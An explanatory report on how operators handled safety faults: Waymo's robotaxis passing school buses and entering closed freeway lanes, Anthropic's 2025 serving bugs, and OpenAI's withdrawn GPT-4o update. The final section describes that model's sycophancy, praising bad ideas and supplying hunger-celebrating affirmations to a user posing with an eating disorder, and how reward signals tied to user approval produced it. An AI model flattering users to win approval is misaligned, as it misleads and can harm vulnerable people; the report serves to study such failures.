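Austin's school district demanded in a letter that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the district could be sure of the repair. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company refused, saying that its recent fixes were sufficient and that its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses.

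The safety researcher Phil Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside the conditions its cars were ready for. Under his proposal, the cars would avoid buses that were picking up or dropping off children until Waymo could prove to school districts that it had solved the problem. If a car met one anyway, it would shut down safely. Koopman suggests that Waymo could avoid known bus routes or scheduled stops when buses use them, which would disrupt service less than halting it across the city for more than eight hours a day.

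The case for a restriction was strongest between the October diagnosis and 17 November, when Waymo knew the cause but some cars still had the fault. The district made its demand three days after that period, so the dispute was about whether anyone could trust the repair yet.

### Violations after the repair

In its letter, the district counted five violations after 5 November, the day Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place, and took them as proof that the updates were not working. But the rollout continued until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not yet have had the hotfix.

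Later violations are better evidence. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*, the school district's police chief says that on 1 December a bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before a Waymo car passed it. The district's count of violations had risen to 24 by mid-January 2026, according to Ekbatani, though Education Week (2026) gives 23 for the same month.

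In early December, the district had also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed. A test like this can reveal a consistent fault, such as failing to recognise one make of bus, but it cannot rule out a rare one. Even if the cars had behaved correctly in 100 separate encounters, their failure rate could still plausibly have been 3%, because a system with that rate gets through 100 encounters without a failure about 5% of the time.

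The best-documented violation after the repair had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from a distance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a query to an assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

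Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Four passed it while the Waymo car was stopped, and the fifth followed the Waymo car past it.

In this case the car had stopped and was still waiting when a remote assistant wrongly told it that there was no active school bus. The hotfix could have worked as intended and still made no difference, because it changed how the software weighs an obstruction, not how the car responds to an assistant's answer. A repair would have to prevent such answers or keep the car from acting on them, perhaps by giving assistants a better view, requiring a second opinion, or keeping the car stopped when its own sensors detect a stop arm. In December, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the criteria its software and remote assistants use to decide whether to pass a stopped bus.

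The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not determined a probable cause. It is also investigating other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January and, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, one on 25 March.

In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had adequately fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the review, called a recall query, covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

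NHTSA opened the query, RQ26006, without finding that the repair had failed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to identify what caused the later incidents, and remote assistance may be one of the causes. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential, and lists eight citations from the Austin district.

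### Why the counts do not settle the matter

A majority of incidents after the repair sounds like proof that it failed, but the period after the repair may simply have been longer. Let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the rates of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the repair, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ the numbers of encounters. Most incidents will come after the repair whenever

*r*₁*n*₁ > *r*₀*n*₀, or *r*₁ / *r*₀ > *n*₀ / *n*₁

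About nine weeks passed between the broad deployment of the faulty release and the end of the rollout. If NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026, the period after the repair contained roughly 36 school weeks. Suppose the cars met 1,000 stopped buses in each of these weeks:

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 9 | 36 |
| Encounters | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Illegal passes | 18 | 22 |
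| Illegal passes per 1,000 encounters | 2.0 | 0.6 |

In this invented example, 55% of the illegal passes come after the repair, although it has cut the rate by about 70%.

The conclusion changes if NHTSA took most of its incidents from Waymo's answers to the information request, which were due on 20 January 2026. That date was only about six school weeks after the rollout ended. If most of the incidents happened after the repair, the rate per encounter would then have gone up, unless encounters became much more frequent.

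In Austin, by contrast, violations became less frequent. The district had recorded 19 by 20 November and five more by mid-January, a drop from 1.5 a week to about 0.6. But schools were closed for part of the second period, and the number of Waymo cars on Austin's roads may have changed. Most of Austin's violations up to January came before the end of the rollout, so NHTSA's majority presumably includes many incidents from other cities or later months.

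The lack of citations since March is more encouraging, if Waymo's statement is correct. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the recall query. At 0.6 violations a week, Austin alone would have had about 12. If a third of these had led to citations, Waymo would have received four on average, and the chance of receiving none would have been about 2%. A change in how often police cite violations could also explain the lack of citations. Even a real improvement would not show that the November hotfix was enough, because Waymo may have made other changes in the meantime.

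Neither the district's letter nor Waymo's recall report gives Waymo's share of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, which also limits the comparison with human drivers. Ekbatani reports that Austin's buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or roughly 190 per school week. Waymo's 1.5 a week in the autumn of 2025 was about 0.8% of that. Waymo cars passed illegally less often than average only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

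NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was in use at each incident. If the encounters were also broken down by date and software version, the agency could calculate the incident rate per encounter for each release and see whether it fell after the hotfix.

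## Waymo and closed freeway lanes: restricting operation while a fix is made

Waymo's cars kept driving near school buses while the company fixed the school-bus fault. In 2026, when its cars began entering freeway lanes that road crews had closed, Waymo instead limited where they could drive until its engineers had changed the software. Such a restriction can take effect within a day, but a narrow one works only if the operator knows where the hazard is. Twice that year, Waymo let its cars use freeways under rules meant to keep them away from closures, and each time some still drove into closed lanes.

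### Thirteen entries in the spring

Waymo had offered freeway trips to the public for about five months when its cars began driving into closed construction zones. Its account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more such entries followed on 19 April. The closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could have known about them. Its Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until "operational mitigations" were in place, including better awareness of closures. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, interprets these mitigations as rules such as not driving in construction zones that appear on the map.

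On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Passenger Elliot Slade later described a ride that Koopman counts among the seven. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Slade and his fiancée were riding from San Mateo to San Francisco when the lanes around them began to merge. He saw construction signs and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it through the construction zone. On 19 May, Waymo took its cars off all freeways, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Off the Kuff's *Another Waymo recall*.

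The recall report gives two causes, joined by "and/or". The car may fail to recognise the construction zone, or it may give too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. For example, if traffic ahead brakes hard and the lane behind the cones is empty, steering between the cones avoids a collision in the next few seconds, so a planner that gives most weight to the braking cars may choose it. As with the school buses, a sensible rule then takes priority when it shouldn't, and engineers can change its priority. A car that does not recognise the zone needs a different repair. The report does not break the 13 entries down by cause, so it is hard to judge which part of the repair mattered most.

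### What the June software changed

The remedy acts at several points in a drive. The right-hand column below is not Waymo's, but follows from how the changes work.

| Point in the drive | What Waymo changed | When it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the route | Operational changes that identify planned construction zones and help keep cars out | Waymo does not know about the closure |
| Approaching the closure | Better recognition of construction zones | The signs or cones look unfamiliar |
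| Choosing a lane | More weight on construction zones compared with other hazards | The car has not recognised the zone |
| Inside the zone | Lower speed and a better response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | The car detects no sign of the zone |
| After an entry | More ways for remote assistants to help | Help arrives too late |

Most of these changes depend on recognition. If the car mistakes a row of cones for stray objects, giving more weight to construction zones won't help. The speed reduction depends less on recognition, because the car only has to detect that it may be in a construction zone. Engineers can set a lower threshold for slowing down than for refusing to enter a lane. Slowing down unnecessarily delays the trip and may add some risk from faster traffic behind, but wrongly refusing a lane could leave the car stopped on an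 open freeway.

Speed also limits what a remote assistant can do. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, says in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that the delay in remote help becomes a big issue at 70 mph. A car at that speed covers 31 metres a second, so if an assistant needs ten seconds to look at the scene and answer, the car travels more than 300 metres. At 35 mph it travels half as far, so slowing down early also makes remote help more useful.

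Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. The return was probably gradual, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still reported it as news on 29 July.

### Eleven more in the autumn

The fault came back in October. Waymo's recall 26E086 lists eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 4,488 recalled vehicles, which appears to be the whole driverless fleet. This time the recall includes Waymo's sixth-generation driving system as well as the fifth.

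Two incidents in early November drew most of the attention. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for roadworks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. This police manoeuvre is called a traffic break. As Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake, which gives crews a gap in traffic to clear debris or a crash. The road ahead of the patrol cars is then empty but effectively closed.

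Also on 6 November, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive. The aim was to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had marked off with cones. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo notified NHTSA of these entries.

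California then imposed a much wider restriction. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The decision became public on 17 November, and Waymo announced the same day that it was also pausing freeway trips elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had such trips: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The cars kept running on other roads.

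Waymo filed the recall on 19 November without a software remedy. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company said it was still working on the closed-lane remedy and that the update it had finished was for officers' hand signals. This conflicts with what Hawkins said on KJZZ a few days after the filing, that Waymo had already sent its fleet an update for these problems. On 30 November, Rivers still described the halt on freeway trips as the only measure in place.

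### Reading the counts

Three entries within three days of the tighter limits look worse than the earlier rate of eight in 37 days, which would produce about 0.65 entries in three days on average. At that rate, if entries were independent, three or more would occur in a three-day period only about 3% of the time.

But the entries are not independent, because all the cars run similar software. If one car misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it as well. If the three Burlingame entries are among the eight, as they presumably are, 18 of the year's 24 listed entries came from just four days. The three cars on 9 November may have met a single closure that the limits did not cover. Their entries show that the limits had a gap, but they don't show that the limits made anything worse.

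Because the entries were clustered, another simple measure would be to bar the whole fleet from a stretch of road as soon as one car has entered a closure there. This would only work if someone noticed the first entry within minutes. A car that has not recognised the closure will not report it, so the warning would have to come from a passenger, the police or a separate monitor.

The June software may well have reduced the failure rate, but it did not remove the fault. Waymo listed 13 entries into closed lanes in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, when the fleet was larger. It is hard to tell how much the software helped because, as with the school buses, calculating a failure rate would also require the number of encounters. The comparison also leaves out the summer, for which neither recall lists any entries.

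### Why a restriction is quick and why it leaks

A restriction is quick to apply because it doesn't change how the car drives. The operator changes the map or the rules for assigning trips, and doesn't need to know what causes the fault. A mistake in the restriction is easy to reverse, and there is less to retest than after a change to the driving software. After the entries into closed lanes on 18 May, Waymo halted freeway driving in one day, whereas the new software reached the last car after 42 days.

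The difficulty is in deciding what to restrict. Let *n* be the number of times in a week that the cars would meet a closure, *q* the chance that a car wrongly enters one, and *k* the share of closures that the operator knows about and avoids. The expected number of entries is

*E* = *nq*(1 − *k*)

Suppose the cars would meet 500 closures a week and wrongly enter one in 100. Without a restriction, there would be five entries a week. If Waymo knows about 80% of the closures and keeps its cars away from them, one entry a week remains. To get down to one a year, it would have to know about 99.6% of them. These estimates are optimistic, because the closures Waymo doesn't know about are probably the ones crews set up at short notice with fewer signs, where the car is also more likely to make a mistake.

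Waymo cannot realistically keep a list that includes 99.6% of closures. Crews move cones during the night, and police close lanes after crashes. A traffic break has no fixed location because it moves with the patrol cars. Waymo also has no easy way to measure *k*, since it may learn that a closure was missing from its list only when a car drives into it.

Halting all freeway driving avoids the problem, because the operator can always tell whether a road is a freeway. This sets *k* to 1 for every freeway closure, including those nobody has reported. But passengers lose every freeway trip, including the great majority that would not have encountered a closure, and a ride across town or to the airport can take much longer.

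A narrower restriction can still be safe if the car has a fallback for the hazards it still encounters. Koopman's proposal for school buses included a safe shutdown, which could have worked because the cars did stop for the buses at first. A shutdown does not help a car that fails to recognise a closure, because it would have to recognise the closure to shut down.

### Flooded roads

Waymo used the same kind of restriction for floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. It detected the water and slowed but did not stop. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* adds that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away.

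On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where flooding was more likely on faster roads. The limits applied to all 3,791 affected vehicles at once. The company decided on a recall four days later.

In this case the car detected the water but responded to it wrongly. The fault is difficult to fix because depth is hard to judge from the surface, and a car that stops for every large puddle on a 40 mph road creates a new danger. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed its report on 6 May. In its acknowledgement letter, NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the remedy.

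Waymo cannot know exactly which road will flood either, but it can base the restriction on factors such as heavy rain in the forecast and which roads tend to flood. It has no comparable warning that a crew is about to put out cones. The area restricted for flooding will usually be much larger than the flood, so Waymo loses some trips its cars could have made safely. TechCrunch reported in June that Waymo had at times paused service during severe weather. This approach can miss a flood from a burst water main on a dry day, but most floods follow rain.

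### An officer hidden from view

The other recall Waymo filed on 19 November, 26E087, concerns a fault with a much more specific cause. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it. On 8 May, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

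The car had understood the order but apparently followed it only while the officer was in view. Its behaviour fits the rule

go if the way is clear and no officer is signalling "stop" now

when it should have been closer to

go if the way is clear and the officer's last order was not "stop"

Waymo describes the repair only as a better response to manual commands, so the second rule is a guess at what changed. That rule would also need to let the order lapse at some point or let a remote assistant release the car. Otherwise, if the officer left while a truck blocked the car's view, the car would wait forever.

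Engineers can test such a repair by simulating an officer who stops the car, letting a truck block the car's view of the officer for one, five and then thirty seconds, and checking each time that the car stays stopped. The cause is the same at every intersection, so Waymo does not need to know where officers will be directing traffic.

Closed lanes are harder to test because cones, signs, barriers and work vehicles can be arranged in so many ways. The way the software learns may add to the difficulty. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* cites Koopman's view, from an interview with The Verge, that Waymo has struggled with subtle details such as a gap between two cones since it moved to "end-to-end" AI. If he is right, engineers may have no written rule about cones to correct and would have to retrain the system with more examples, which could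 cause regressions. Koopman is an outside expert, and the June recall report neither confirms nor rules out his explanation.

A specific cause did not lead to a quick repair:

| Fault | Event | Restriction | Software repair on all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | 20 April | Same day | Still in development on 6 May |
| Closed lanes, spring | 18 May | Next day | After 42 days |
| Closed lanes, autumn | 9 November | After 2 days in California, 8 days elsewhere | None by 30 November |
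| Officer's hand signal | 8 May | None reported | After 182 days |

Waymo began sending out the hand-signal update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. In the meantime, its cars apparently kept driving through intersections where an officer might be directing traffic. A narrow restriction would have had the same weakness as the freeway limits, because an officer may need to direct traffic at any intersection after a power cut or a crash. The update has not been in use long enough to tell whether it works.

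### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's answer

In June, before the second round, Koopman argued that Waymo had three times kept operating after a quick fix that it said had dealt with a problem, and that more incidents had followed each time. His three cases were the school buses, the floods and the construction zones. He concluded that temporary restrictions of this kind are hard to get right because unexpected situations are so common.

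The construction zones are the strongest evidence for his view. Waymo reported that it put mitigations in place after the April entries and that seven more cars entered closed lanes in May. The three entries on 9 November fit the same pattern, as they came right after another attempt at narrower limits. The school-bus violations that continued after the software change also support his view, although at least one had a different immediate cause.

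Koopman has less evidence on floods. The recall report lists one event, after which Waymo restricted operation the same day, and Koopman does not describe a later event. But the report calls the 20 April restrictions "additional", so Waymo may already have had some flood restrictions that failed to keep the car in San Antonio off the flooded road. That would fit his argument, though the report does not describe any earlier restrictions.

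Koopman also thinks Waymo should have acted after the first entry on 11 April. Halting freeway service that day would have prevented the five entries on 19 April. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a company that stopped service after every odd event would rarely operate. But even one car driving at speed into an area where people may be working is serious enough to justify an immediate review, and the first committee meeting recorded in Waymo's report was nine days later. Koopman also points out that the recalls came only after prominent news stories. This point is weaker, and he acknowledges that it does not prove the stories caused the recalls.

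Waymo has told news outlets that it acted on its own initiative. In June it told Engadget that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving, informed regulators and decided to file a recall. In November it called its two new recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The timing supports Waymo's account for May, when it halted freeway driving the day after the entries and more than three weeks before it reported the defect to NHTSA. The timing does not support it in the same way for November, because California had already banned the cars from its freeways when Waymo announced the national halt. A voluntary recall shows that a company reported a fault, but it does not show that the fix works.

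Waymo also points to its injury record. Engadget reported in June that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars have 92% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. If these figures are right, they are a strong argument for the fleet as a whole. But they are very little help in judging how the cars handle closed lanes, because a fault that could kill a road worker would hardly change the average. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 8. If driving into construction zones caused one more, the reduction would fall from 92% to 91%.

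The lack of injuries in the closed lanes themselves is also weak evidence of safety. Waymo reports no collisions in the 11 autumn entries, but 11 entries are too few to rule out a collision risk as high as 24% per entry. The clustering weakens the evidence further, because several entries at the same quiet construction site provide less evidence than the same number at different sites.

The injury record is therefore a good reason to let the cars keep driving on city streets while the freeway fault remains unresolved, and Koopman's examples do not show that they are more dangerous there than human drivers. Before the cars return to freeways, Waymo needs evidence of how they handle closures. It can collect some without running driverless cars, because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps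 Stack Up*. If the cars passed 3,000 different closures without trying to enter one, Waymo could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. Changing the relevant software during the test would weaken that result, because the earlier closures would have tested a different version.

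## Language-model services: serving bugs and a withdrawn update

Faults in a language model can be much harder to notice than a car driving between cones into a closed lane, because a user who gets a slightly worse answer never sees the one the model would have given a week earlier. In 2025, two companies described in unusual detail how such faults had reached their users. Anthropic traced weeks of poor answers to the software that runs its Claude models. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because its training had taught the model to flatter people. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts. Users' published examples can confirm the symptoms, but outsiders cannot check the causes or the shares of requests affected.

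### From a request to an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, the software uses top-p sampling, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99.

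Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the probabilities are 0.95 for "Paris", 0.03 for "located", 0.01 for "Lyon" and 0.01 for all other options combined. With a threshold of 0.99, the software chooses among the first three and picks "Paris" about 96% of the time.

The model's weights are only one part of this process. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Claude runs on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and that each needs its own optimisations. Other software decides which server handles each request. A fault in any of these parts can make the answers worse even if the weights haven't changed.

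### Anthropic's three bugs

Users began to complain in early August 2025. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent, and its engineers found three separate bugs.

| Bug | Start | Models | Share of requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing from 4 September, everywhere by 18 September |
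| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | Rollback on 2 September |
| Likeliest token dropped | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | Rollbacks from 4 September, then a new method |

The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests of up to a million tokens. Anthropic does not explain why those servers answered short requests worse. On 29 August, its engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the servers, and accidentally sent many more short requests to those servers. The worst hour came two days later. The bug affected a much smaller share of requests made through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

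The second bug came from a wrong setting on the servers that used Google's TPU chips. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to a token that did not fit. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. After the rollback, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

The third bug had a longer history, going back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token even when it was set to always choose that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The models calculate probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, had switched some steps to 32 bits to save time. In a hypothetical example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010, which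 a 16-bit step rounds to 0.4004. If a 32-bit step finds that the highest probability is 0.4010, and a 16-bit step keeps only tokens that reach this value, the 16-bit step discards the most likely token.

In late August 2025, the engineers rewrote this part of the code to fix the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. Removing it exposed a fault in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens. The approximation should only risk mistakes among the least likely tokens, but with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

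If "Paris" is missing in the earlier example, the software picks "located" three times out of four and "Lyon" the rest of the time. "Located" can still lead to a correct, if clumsy, sentence about the north of the country, but "Lyon" produces a false statement that looks like any other answer.

The bug's symptoms depended on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug only on Haiku 3.5. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September because users' complaints matched the bug, and it rolled back Sonnet 4 without reproducing the bug there. That was reasonable, since returning to the earlier code took little effort and did not require a finished diagnosis. The engineers then switched to exact top-k, which was slightly slower, and worked with the compiler's developers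 on the underlying fault.

### Why the complaints contradicted each other

In the last week of August, one person using Sonnet 4 might have received weak answers, another might have seen Thai characters, and someone else might have noticed nothing unusual. People using Haiku 3.5 could be affected only by the third bug, and people on outside cloud platforms only by the first. Anthropic says the result looked like random degradation and did not point to any single cause.

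Routing widened the differences between users' experiences, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. One programmer could have trouble throughout a session while a colleague using the same prompts had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

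That figure is compatible with a small share of requests because a programming session involves many of them. Even at a constant 0.8%, and without the tendency of follow-ups to go to the same server, the chance that at least one of 45 requests goes astray is

1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 30%

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes normally affect the speed of answers rather than their quality. Two other deployments had also gone out a few days earlier.

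### Why the tests missed the bugs

Before deploying a change widely, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, has engineers try the system by hand, and releases the change to a small "canary" group of users. It says the tests missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Random variation in benchmark scores can hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If that happens to 0.8% of requests, the score drops by 0.16 percentage points. Engineers comparing two runs would need about 500,000 questions in each run to distinguish that drop from chance. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the drop would be 3.2 points, and about 1,250 questions per run would be enough.

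Even a large benchmark will miss a fault if its requests bypass the faulty part. For example, a test that connects directly to a correctly configured server cannot reveal a routing error. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems its users reach, which addresses this problem. It also said it had developed evaluations that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably. Canary groups can also miss faults, because they protect most users from a bad change only if the company measures something that gets worse in the group.

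Faults that produce error messages are much easier to catch than faults that only make answers worse, because software can count error messages automatically but has no comparably simple way to count poor answers. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026. Anthropic announced an investigation six minutes later and ended the problem within two hours, although its first fix did not work for every model. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a fix deployed six minutes after the first notice of errors. In August 2025, by contrast, engineers needed days to find out why Sonnet 4 requests were going wrong, even though the share affected in one hour was larger than in the June 2026 fault.

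Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not see the exchange behind a complaint that Claude had become worse at programming. Users can share a conversation by pressing a thumbs-down button or entering a command in Claude Code, and Anthropic says these reports helped isolate the bugs. But people mostly report what annoys them, so the reports cannot show how often something goes wrong.

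Relaxing the privacy rules would have made debugging faster, but it would have reduced privacy for everyone whose conversations had nothing to do with the bugs. Some checks avoid this loss of privacy. For example, a program could count Thai characters in answers to English questions and report only the total. The weaker answers from the misrouted requests had no such obvious sign. Anthropic promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy, but did not describe them.

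Anthropic also declared the trouble over somewhat early. On 12 September, it reported on its status page that it saw no ongoing issues (*Model output quality*, 2025), but the routing fix took up to four more days to reach all of its own platform.

### How OpenAI's training came to reward flattery

The fault at OpenAI was in the model's weights. In late April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with users far too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this pattern, called sycophancy, as a model pursuing human approval above all else. The updated model praised bad ideas, confirmed people's doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, ChatGPT supplied lines that celebrated hunger.

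OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such an update. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful and liked by users, and their relative weights determine which behaviour the model learns.

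The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The effect of the weights is easiest to see with two signals. Let *A* be an answer's score on the main signal, *B* its score from user ratings and *w* the weight of the main signal. The total reward is

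*R* = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*

OpenAI has not published its weights or scores, so the numbers below are invented. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can answer honestly or with praise:

| Answer | *A* | *B* | *R* with *w* = 0.8 | *R* with *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The honest answer gets a higher total reward when *w* is above two thirds. Below that, training pushes the model towards praise, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal. A modest change in *w* can therefore reverse the behaviour.

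The same arithmetic could explain why separate tests did not reveal the problem. OpenAI tests many small training changes individually and then combines them. Suppose *w* starts at 0.80 and each of two changes lowers it by 0.07. Either change alone lowers it to 0.73, and the honest answer still wins. Together they lower it to 0.66, just below the two-thirds threshold. OpenAI's early assessment was that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually but that combining them may have led to the flattery. It also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, but no evidence that memory does so in general.

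### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, although researchers at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, said that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impression, which it later called the wrong decision.

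The A/B test was weak evidence because, like the training, it relied on users' approval. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which of two answers people prefer. A model trained to win approval will do well on these measures whether or not its answers are good. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence that did not depend on immediate approval from users.

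A short trial also leaves users little time to tire of the praise. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not disclose that testers had warned it of their doubts before the release until it published a fuller account a few days later. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the first account "relatively thin" and welcomed the second.

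### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

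The new prompt worked as an interim measure because it could reach users within hours, but the weights still had the tendency they had learned in training. Restoring the old weights removed that tendency, and OpenAI already knew how that version behaved. Retraining would have taken longer and could have introduced another regression. A rollback also discards the good parts of an update, which here included attempts to make better use of memory and fresher data.

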